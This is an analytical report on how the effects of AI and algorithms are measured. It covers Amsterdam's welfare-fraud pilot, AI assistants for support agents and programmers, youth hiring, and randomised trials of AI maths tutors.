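The council argued that treating age as a sign of risk was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without enough transparency or democratic control. Above all, it thought the intrusion was out of proportion to a problem that affected about 3% of applications. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalled that the council had wanted to know whether the system was "to my advantage or disadvantage".

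Officials could partly answer the argument about proportion, because caseworkers already read every application. A model that led to fewer investigations would have reduced the intrusion. But that benefit was only a forecast, and applicants would be harmed if the forecast was wrong, as it turned out to be.

In response to the council's advice, the developers removed age and other variables that could introduce bias, and reduced the number of inputs. But the council had objected to the whole project, and the city used its advice only to improve the design. De Koning doubted that the council would ever have agreed, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system and feared another scandal. That may be true, but it also suggests that nothing the members said could have stopped the pilot. City council members, who could have weighed the objection politically, learned of the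 project only in the month it was due to launch.

Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three studies with more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. Many accepted some loss of accuracy in return for speed, but benefit recipients were more reluctant than others, which suggests that officials cannot simply guess what recipients think.

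People who did not receive benefits also overestimated how far recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients were better at judging the other group's views. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human raised trust only slightly. The choices were hypothetical and concerned decisions on benefits, not the selection of people to investigate, so the results may not transfer exactly to Amsterdam. They still show why a poll of the whole population is a poor substitute for asking recipients. Only about a fifth of respondents in the representative US sample received benefits, so non-recipients' opinions dominated the average.

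### A failed model and a partly successful test

The officials' best defence of Smart Check was that people are biased too. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local audit office, the city's executive argued that well-designed algorithms can reduce bias, and that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that ending the pilot meant returning to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, but did not accept this as a reason to automate it.

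De Zwart rejected the idea that a technical correction could make such profiling fair, and asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Amnesty International wants governments to stop using risk-profiling algorithms altogether, as van Trigt (2026) reports in *Amnesty International*. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions.

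Smart Check failed as a tool for selecting applications, because it led to more investigations without a demonstrated gain in finding errors. The pilot did work as a safeguard, because it exposed problems that the tests on stored data had missed, and the city stopped before the model could affect many thousands of people. However, the trial harmed those whom the model wrongly flagged, and the city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

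The pilot worked less well as a measurement. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but even that might not have been enough to show whether it was biased. If 5% of men and 6.1% of women were wrongly flagged, a trial would need about 6,800 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would take more than eight pilots of the same size, and testing for bias against smaller groups would take even longer. A city that demands certainty about every group will probably never approve such a model, however fair it is. It would do better to agree beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it needs to detect a gap of that size.

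The city could also test its caseworkers by the same standard. In a 2024 letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not fully prevent bias because every human has it. He announced a pilot that would add random checks to those staff make in response to warning signs. Random checks would show how often errors occur among people nobody suspects, which the city could not learn from caseworkers' records or Smart Check's training data. If investigators did not know which cases were random, the city could also compare how they judge each group. But at an error rate of 3%, about 970 of every 1,000 people checked at random would have made no error, so the checks would have to be much lighter than a full investigation.

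## AI assistants at work: which workers gain

When a US software company introduced an AI assistant for its customer-support agents, it could train only a few agents at a time. This created a good comparison group, which Amsterdam's pilot had lacked. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) compared agents who had the assistant with colleagues who were still waiting for it. They found that the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by much more for new and less skilled agents. The most skilled agents resolved no more problems than before, and the quality of their work fell slightly.

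### A rollout in stages

The company's agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions from small US businesses by chat. The assistant was a version of OpenAI's GPT trained further on past chats, including those by the company's best agents. It suggested both replies and links to technical documents. Agents could ignore its suggestions, and on average they followed 38% of them.

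The data cover 3 million chats and 5,172 agents, 1,636 of whom got the assistant, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Each first had to attend a three-hour online session, which only two people were qualified to lead. The company had also paid for a limited number of licences. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that someone was always free to answer customers. The average share of a team with the assistant rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

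In a *staggered rollout* like this one, people who have not yet received a tool serve as the comparison group for those who have. The raw figures show why Brynjolfsson and colleagues needed one:

| Agents | Problems resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Never had the assistant | 1.7 |
| Had the assistant later, before they got it | 2.0 |
| The same group, after they got it | 2.5 |

Comparing agents who used the assistant with agents who never had it suggests a gain of 47%, but the users were already better at the job. Comparing the same users before and after they got the assistant gives a lower estimate of 25%, but agents also improve with practice. Without the assistant, a new agent went from solving about 1.8 problems an hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months.

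The researchers instead used *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose one agent gets the assistant in November and goes from 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5. A colleague with the same experience, who won't get it until January, goes from 2.0 to 2.2 over the same weeks. The estimated effect is:

(2.5 − 2.0) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 0.3

With thousands of agents and many start dates, a regression does the same job:

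y = agent + month + tenure + β × AI + error

Here y is the number of problems an agent resolves per hour in a given month, and AI is 1 if the agent has the assistant and 0 if not. The first three terms adjust for lasting differences between agents, events that affect everyone (such as tax season) and the usual improvement with time in the job. β is the effect of the assistant after these adjustments, estimated at 0.30 more problems an hour, or 15.2%. Without the adjustments for individual agents and tenure, the estimate was 23.9%.

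The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the assistant. That would be wrong if managers had given it first to agents who were about to improve. As a check, the researchers used the date each agent's team started using the assistant, which depends less on any one person's performance, and the estimate rose to 0.55. They also examined a small pilot in which the company randomly chose who got the assistant. They could not identify its control group, but the 22 agents with access improved about as much, relative to other colleagues, as agents did in the main study. The evidence that the assistant helped is strong, but the size of the gain is less certain.

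A simple regression on data from a staggered rollout can also give a misleading estimate if the effect grows over time, because the regression sometimes uses early starters as the comparison group for later ones. Newer methods avoid these comparisons, and most of them gave larger estimates.

### Large gains for beginners, none for the best

The researchers ranked agents by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction over three months, before the agents got the assistant, so that its effect could not influence the ranking. They then divided the agents into fifths and estimated the effect for each fifth, allowing for time in the job. With the assistant, the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before.

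A separate analysis by experience, which controlled for skill, gave a similar result. With the assistant, agents in their first month resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year in the job did not improve. Agents with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months' experience did without it.

Chance can produce a pattern like this, because agents who rank low after a few bad months will probably improve whatever the company does, while some at the top will slip back. But performance rose at every skill level after the company introduced the assistant, and the researchers found no strong sign that the best agents fell back towards the average.

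A more likely explanation is that the assistant passes on what the best agents already know, so they learn little from it. Its suggestions may also distract them or tempt them to accept a quick answer. The best agents' resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly but significantly. These declines are not visible in the averages for all agents, where the resolution rate rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

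*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a sharper contrast in a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. With an AI assistant, the weakest fifth of customer-service agents responded about 12% faster, while the strongest fifth responded about 9% more slowly. Customers of the strongest agents also became 3.5 percentage points more likely to get in touch again within ten minutes, which suggests that more of them still had a problem. Customers of the weakest agents showed no such change.

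The weaker agents' gains may come partly from learning. When the American assistant broke down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced. This suggests that using the assistant had not eroded their skills, a risk that the study of AI tutors examines more directly.

### Experienced programmers in early 2025

Experienced programmers did even worse with AI than the best support agents, at least with the tools of early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on large, well-known open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour.

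The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Most developers who used it chose Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. They recorded their screens and reported the time they spent on each task, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The effect was:

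S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (S = 0.19), with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Before the trial, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had forecast a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%.

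Even in 2025, METR's result applied only to a narrow group of developers. They knew their projects extremely well and worked to strict quality standards, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. In a trial at Google in the summer of 2024, 96 engineers worked on a complex task set by the researchers, and those with AI needed about 21% less time, although the confidence interval was wide (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, *How much does AI impact development speed?*, 2024). METR's slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because programmers use much more capable tools. The developers' mistaken belief is still relevant because many companies judge AI tools by asking the people who use them.

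### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data an unreliable signal because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

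Some developers turned the trial down because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Random assignment can't correct for this, because it happens only after a developer has submitted a task. Suppose that a developer has 100 tasks that would all take equally long without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on 60 of them and 70% on the other 40. The true average saving is:

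(60 × 10% + 40 × 70%) / 100 = 34%

If the developer holds back half of the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial will find:

(60 × 10% + 20 × 70%) / 80 = 25%

The comparison would be fair for the 80 tasks in the trial but would understate how much AI helps the developer overall. Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger than its estimates. Higher pay might bring some of the missing developers back, but as the tools improve, fewer people will want to be in the comparison group.

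Companies can instead study people who adopt a tool by choice. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. Some adopted Claude Code or GitHub Copilot CLI, two agents that can carry out programming tasks semi-independently. They estimate that these engineers merged 24% more *pull requests* than they would have otherwise. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, and merging it means accepting it. The increase lasted all four months and came on top of any benefit from older AI tools the engineers already had.

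Since these engineers chose to adopt the agents, something else, such as starting a new project, may explain part of the increase. Busy engineers were also more likely to try Copilot CLI. Earlier field experiments, which gave AI tools to randomly chosen developers, had less consistent results. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that some found no significant change in merged pull requests and others a clear increase. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) notes that several such experiments together showed an average output gain of 26%, with larger gains for developers newer to their company.

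AI probably now speeds up programmers on average, including many experienced ones, but no trial has reliably measured by how much. For output, the Microsoft figure of about 24% is the most useful guide because it comes from recent agents in daily use. METR's estimate for its returning developers suggests a similar gain, since taking 18% less time per task allows about 22% more tasks (1 / 0.82). Both figures could already be out of date because the tools have kept improving since the data were collected.

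The Microsoft data also show that whether engineers try an AI tool can depend on their colleagues. Copilot CLI was available to every engineer in the adoption analysis, but an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high if more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager already used it as if none did. Engineers whose colleagues don't use the tool may therefore miss out on its benefits, even though they have access to it.

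### When the measures disagree

How large the benefit looks depends heavily on what researchers measure. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers and academics. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable AI made their work, the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

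| Study | Measure | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less time |
| | Recorded time | 19% more time |
| METR survey, 2026 | Self-reported speed | 3 times as fast |
| | Self-reported value of work | 1.4 to 2 times as much |
| Microsoft engineers, 2026 | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Customer support, 2020–21 | Problems resolved per hour | 15% more |
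| | Customer satisfaction | No clear change |

**Self-report** is least reliable when people have to imagine what would have happened without AI. The developers in METR's first trial only had to keep track of time to report their hours, but to estimate their speed-up they had to guess how long the same task would have taken without AI. People can also guess too low. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that participants in a trial of GitHub's Copilot coding assistant finished a set task 56% faster but estimated their gain at only about 35%. A company therefore can't correct its employees' estimates by discounting them by a fixed amount.

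METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group in the survey, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

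**Output counts** can rise without anyone doing more useful work. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may write longer code that does the same thing, or lead developers to split their work into smaller pull requests. If engineers split a quarter of their changes in two, merged pull requests would rise by 25%, about as much as they did at Microsoft. There is no evidence that this happened there, but we can't rule it out from the count alone. Murphy-Hill and colleagues themselves warn that counting merged pull requests is not the same as measuring the value they deliver.

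**Time taken** is a better measure if researchers fix the tasks in advance, as METR did. But it is a poor measure of value when AI changes which tasks people choose. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard far faster than they could by hand, even though the project may hardly need one. Some developers in the second trial also said that the quality of their code, or how much they documented and tested it, differed depending on whether they could use AI.

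**Quality** problems often create work for other people. A programmer may finish sooner but leave a colleague with more code to check, and a support agent may close a chat with a customer who soon comes back. An employer can detect some of these problems by recording reviewers' hours, later bug fixes and repeat contacts, and linking them to the person who used the AI.

### People the company does not hire

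A study of a company's current staff leaves out the people the company decides not to hire. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, as in the customer-support study, a company needs about 13% fewer hours for the same number of problems (1 − 1/1.15). By industry estimates, 60% of call-centre agents leave each year. The company could make the whole cut in less than three months by not replacing them, without dismissing anyone, and the remaining agents might all be better off. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on total employment or pay at the company they studied, so they could not tell whether anything like this happened.

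Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data on 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month from the payroll company ADP. They divided occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with. They found no sign of widespread job losses. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment in their sample grew by 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%.

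Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three:

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose their jobs more often than before, so the gap came from employers hiring fewer of them. The gap was larger for young women, who more often work in exposed occupations.

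The strongest evidence that AI is partly responsible comes from how people use it. The researchers used Anthropic's data on conversations with Claude, which separate cases where AI does a task from cases where it assists a person. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where AI mainly does the task. There was no such decline where AI mainly assists, and employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster there. The decline in exposed jobs was also steepest in the states that use Claude most.

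Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say clearly that they have not shown a causal effect, and their own checks give reasons for caution. The table compares employment growth among the youngest workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations:

| Data | Gap in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payroll records, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| The same, allowing for each occupation's share of graduates | −9 |
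| Payroll records, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| US Census Bureau survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 (interval −5.5 to +1.1) |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI also hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

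The census survey suggests that the gap is smaller nationally than at ADP's clients, which tend to be large. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference.

Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already declining relative to other occupations before ChatGPT appeared. By November 2022 they were back at about their pre-pandemic level, and they have kept falling since, so a return to normal can't explain most of the later decline. Remote work remains a possible cause, because another research team found that accounting for it greatly weakened the link between AI and the decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find this in the ADP data.

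### Why Danish researchers found so little

The largest study that links AI use to individual pay records found almost no effect. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records. It used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, it found no difference in pay or working hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The same was true of daily users.

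This agrees with the US payroll records, in which base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. The findings differ on hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at those that did not. This suggests that the employer's own use of AI did not cause the decline.

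Timing explains part of the difference between the two studies. The Danish records end in December 2024, before most programmers had AI agents, while the US gap continued to widen until mid-2026. Timing can't explain the whole difference, because the US gap was already large by the end of 2024.

The two studies also make different comparisons. The American study compares occupations, so it picks up anything else that hit exposed occupations at the same time, including remote work. The Danish study compares workplaces in the same occupations, which removes those shared influences but can also remove some of AI's effect. For example, AI might reduce hiring at a workplace that the study counts as a non-adopter, either because the employer expects to use AI later or because it has lost customers to a rival that already does.

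The Danish comparison is also less clear because about 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used them at work. The study is still good evidence that employers who encouraged chatbots did not quickly cut their young staff, but it is weaker evidence that AI had no effect on young people's job prospects across the whole labour market.

Together, the findings make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in some exposed jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much. Researchers could narrow the range of estimates if they had payroll records that also showed which employers use AI and for what. ADP's data can't currently show this because the employers are anonymous.

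### Who gets the gain

Customers of the US software company benefited modestly. Their chats became 3.7 minutes shorter on average, and they were no less satisfied. The benefit depended on which agent they reached, and the company assigned each customer to whichever agent was free. Beginners gave better help than before, but the best agents may have given slightly worse help.

Customers were politer to agents and asked for a supervisor less often, and new agents became less likely to quit. Some agents may also have earned more, since bonuses for speed and resolved problems made up an estimated 20 to 40% of a typical agent's pay, but the researchers had no individual pay data.

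Elsewhere, workers who stay in the same job have gained little in pay. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks. But earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who moved to a new occupation than for other employed workers. There were too few of these movers to affect the average, and people who are ready to change occupation may differ from others in ways that also raise their pay. US base pay figures may also miss some gains because they leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid jobs exposed to AI.

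If output rises and pay does not, the employer is the most likely to gain. If hourly pay stayed the same, the support company's labour cost per resolved problem would fall by about 13%, before the cost of the assistant. METR also assumes that employers, rather than employees, capture the value of AI tools. But none of these studies measured profits, and the Danish researchers had no company accounts after 2022. Part of the gain may go to customers through lower prices, or to the companies that sell the AI. The gain may also be smaller than it looks if people fill the time they save with less important work.

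The company's best agents have the strongest claim to a larger share of the gains. The assistant was trained on their chats, and it helped their less skilled colleagues without raising their own output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for such data, partly because the assistant may get worse at solving new problems if the best agents stop writing their own answers. This company would know whom to pay, since it had already identified its top agents to train the assistant.

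## AI tutors: practice scores and later exams

Students can do worse after losing an AI tutor than if they had never had one, whereas the support agents kept some of their gains when their assistant broke down. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school got different kinds of help with maths practice and then took an exam without help. A plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. A chatbot built to give hints raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged.

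### Three versions of the same lesson

The experiment ran in autumn 2023 in about 50 classes in grades 9 to 11. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's maths. An earlier version of the article, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the three parts of a session:

1. The teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board.
2. Students worked through practice problems with whatever help their class had.
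3. They took an exam without notes, laptops or AI. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

Practice and exam scores both counted towards students' grades. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for all four sessions. The comparison group had textbooks and notes. The "GPT Base" group also had a chat window connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions telling the model to help the student solve the problem. The "GPT Tutor" group had the same window, but its instructions told the model to give hints and never the full solution. These instructions also included each problem's correct answer and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written.

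| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The table shows the comparison group's average share of the marks and the estimated effect of each chatbot. The exam loss with GPT Base is better established than its exact size. The 95% interval runs from about 1 to 10 percentage points, and a simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, puts the loss at 3.5 points (about 11%) instead of 5.4 (17%).

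For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. Students who more than doubled their practice scores did not learn measurably more than students with a textbook. The exam came right after practice, so it didn't measure how much students remembered weeks later.

### Copying the answer

Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying its answers instead of working out the problems. GPT Base's mistakes might also have misled them. The researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. In 42% of its replies it used a wrong method, and in 8% it made an arithmetic mistake.

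If the chatbot's wrong methods had misled students, they should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. The researchers found no significant sign of this. During practice, the chatbot's arithmetic mistakes lowered students' scores about as much as its wrong methods did, although students should find arithmetic mistakes easier to spot. Both results suggest that students were copying the chatbot's answers.

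GPT Base's errors may have caused some of the harm. On a problem that GPT Base always got right, the estimated exam loss is 3.5 percentage points. Adding the estimated effect of its errors, at their average rates, brings the loss to about 5.5 points. Errors would account for roughly a third of the harm, but these estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

The chat logs provide more direct evidence of copying. In the first session, 38% of students' opening messages to GPT Base repeated the text of the question, 29% asked for the answer, and only 8% asked for help. By the fourth session, 36% asked for the answer. Students with GPT Tutor changed their approach over time, and in their fourth session the most common opening message was an attempted answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). They also sent more messages and spent 13% more time with the chatbot.

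Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct solution. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences, but other researchers have since varied only how students use a tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found six such experiments. In four of them, steering students away from ready-made answers raised later test scores. In the other two, a chatbot with built-in support did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but did not raise their exam scores.

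### What students and dashboards miss

The Turkish students who had used GPT Base did not notice the harm. They judged their own learning and exam performance no worse than the comparison group judged theirs. Students who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than the comparison group, but they had not. The GPT Base group was willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time for AI help than the comparison group was, and the GPT Tutor group about four more.

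The company behind a tutor like this would probably track problems solved, messages sent and user satisfaction. Students with either chatbot clearly solved more practice problems than students with only the textbook. A dashboard of practice scores would therefore rank GPT Base above no AI, which is the more important comparison and one the exam does not support. The dashboard might still seem trustworthy because it would rank GPT Tutor above GPT Base, as the exam does.

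The company could find out by asking students to answer a few questions without help at the end of a session and comparing their answers with those of students who had practised without AI. It would need to repeat the test later, because a loss can build up or a gain can fade over time.

### Stronger and weaker students

GPT Base narrowed the gap in practice scores between weaker and stronger students, much as AI assistants at work helped the least skilled workers most. It raised scores by 18 percentage points for students with below-median grades the previous year and by 10 points for the others. In the exam, the weaker students lost an estimated 4 points and the stronger ones 7, but the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

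Bastani and colleagues also measured inequality within each class, using an index that economists normally apply to market shares. With both chatbots, the index fell during practice but did not change significantly in the exam. The index measures the spread of scores relative to their average, so it falls even if everyone gains the same number of marks. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 38 points for weaker students and 34 for stronger ones, so much of the apparent levelling comes from the higher average.

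A teacher who saw only the practice scores could conclude that weak students had caught up and stop giving them extra help. Family income may also affect how much students gain in practice. GPT Base raised practice scores by 16 points for students with a private tutor, about 62% of the main sample, and by 9 points for those without one. There was no clear difference between the two groups on the exam.

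### Newer tutors in rich and poor countries

Most newer trials have found gains. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports the results of a trial in Sierra Leone, where Google and Fab AI asked teachers to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their maths lessons. In Nigeria, a World Bank trial described in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* gave secondary students teacher-guided English sessions with Microsoft Copilot. *Five Recent AI Tutoring Studies* summarises an older trial in Ghana of Rori, a maths tutor that students use through WhatsApp.

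Two trials took place in British schools. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, with students' usual revision. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google and the maths platform Eedi, compared tutoring supported by LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with help from human tutors alone.

Several more studies involved university students. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) compared students who could use AI with others who could only browse the web.

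Researchers usually report such results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.25 SD moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. GPT Base caused a loss of about 0.2 SD in Turkey.

| Trial | Students | Outcome | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 1,763 | Maths, eight-week programme | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria | First-year senior secondary | English, six-week programme | +0.23 SD |
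| Ghana, 2023 | 637 | Maths, after eight months | Gain of 5.1 points out of 35, against 2.1 |
| UK, science | 644 | Science test after revision | +0.33 SD |
| UK, maths | 165 | New problems on later topics | 66.2% solved, against 60.7% with human tutors alone |
| US undergraduates | 211 | Knowledge test, immediately | +0.28 SD |
| | 205 | Knowledge test, one week later | +0.21 SD |
| Franco and colleagues | 572 | Exam without AI after studying | No overall effect |

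Some of these gains are less certain than they look. In Sierra Leone, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.49 SD, and Google was testing its own product. In Nigeria, the headline gain of 0.31 SD came from a test that also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which students could learn just by using Copilot. The sessions took place after school, so extra time on English may explain part of the gain. In the British science trial, 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group did not take the final test, and in Ghana a quarter of the students dropped out. J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, lists a larger trial of Rori in *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts*.

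Together, the trials still make it unlikely that AI tutors usually harm learning. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 earlier studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.08 to 0.29. The most favourable results often come from purpose-built tutors. In a Harvard study of fewer than 200 physics students, students learned more than twice as much with such a tutor as in their usual class, and in less time, according to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*.

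A restrictive design is not always necessary. The American undergraduates used ordinary ChatGPT, and most asked it to explain things. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also reports better learning among 334 university students, only some of whom had to read the material before using the tutor.

How students use the tool seems to matter more. Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and compared students who worked with the AI to those who had it write for them. The second group's essays were 1.5 SD better than the comparison group's while AI was available, but 0.14 SD worse a week later without it. Only about seven students were in this group, and they had chosen to work that way, so the result is suggestive at best. But *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three randomised experiments by Liu and colleagues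 in which people did better with AI, then gave up sooner and did worse without it. In those experiments, Contractor and Reyes note, people who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher than people who asked for answers.

The same problem may arise when teachers use AI. A 2025 Turkish trial involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish experiments, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that teachers seemed to be using AI to generate lesson plans and homework "with very minimal interaction", and that the results were not good enough. But several tutors in the British maths trial said they had learned new teaching methods from LearnLM.

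Who gained most differed between the trials. In Sierra Leone, the students who were already strongest gained most, according to The Context's *DeepMind's Sierra Leone RCT* (2026), so the tutor may have widened the gap there. In the American trial, AI mainly moved students up from the middle of the range and made little difference at either end.

### Two and a half years of homework in China

Trials that last weeks can't show what happens when teenagers use whatever AI they like for years. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in a Chinese county over 30 months. They compared students who had started using AI with students who never did, using difference-in-differences.

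Six months or more after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took about 45 minutes instead of 64. Their scores in monthly exams were 20% lower. This loss was small in the first month and took about six months to reach its full size. Among students who had used AI for at least two years, scores were 24% lower in high school entrance exams and 18% lower in university entrance exams, which both cover several years' work.

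How students chose to use AI again made a large difference. About 81% of AI users finished their homework much faster than even the fastest non-users, which suggests that AI was doing the work. Users who took as long as non-users scored about as well as them on exams. Schools could therefore have treated very short homework times as a warning, but a dashboard that counted faster work as a benefit would have shown them as an improvement.

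The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* reports larger losses for younger students (24%) than for older ones (17%), and for boys (21.6%) than for girls (18.4%). High achievers also lost more than others. Students from middle-income families were more likely to use AI than those from the poorest or richest families.

The Chinese loss is hard to accept without a second study. It was 1.4 SD, which would take an average student down to about the 8th percentile, while the loss in Turkey was only about 0.2 SD. Strömberg and colleagues point out that the two losses are close as percentages, at 20% and 17%, but Turkish exam scores varied so much that 17% of the average was a small fraction of an SD. The Chinese loss is larger in SDs partly because marks were averaged over seven to nine subjects, which narrows their spread. Within a single subject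 it is about half as large, but still more than three times the Turkish loss.

The students reported their own starting dates. Nobody assigned them to use AI, so a student might have started because they had lost interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues answer this concern well, because users' and non-users' scores moved together before the users started, and only five students who were not using AI ever had such a large drop within six months. The evidence for a two-year delay is weaker. It depends on students who started by mid-2023, when few in the county used AI, and the researchers could not check for earlier differences in entrance-exam trends. Averaged over all users, the entrance-exam loss was about 7%.

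*Faster Completion, Less Learning* also reports less study time and weaker knowledge among users of a commercial maths platform, which makes harm from unsupervised use more plausible. This harm is probably not inevitable, since in the Chinese county the loss after five months of use shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers adapted.

### If the tool is always at hand

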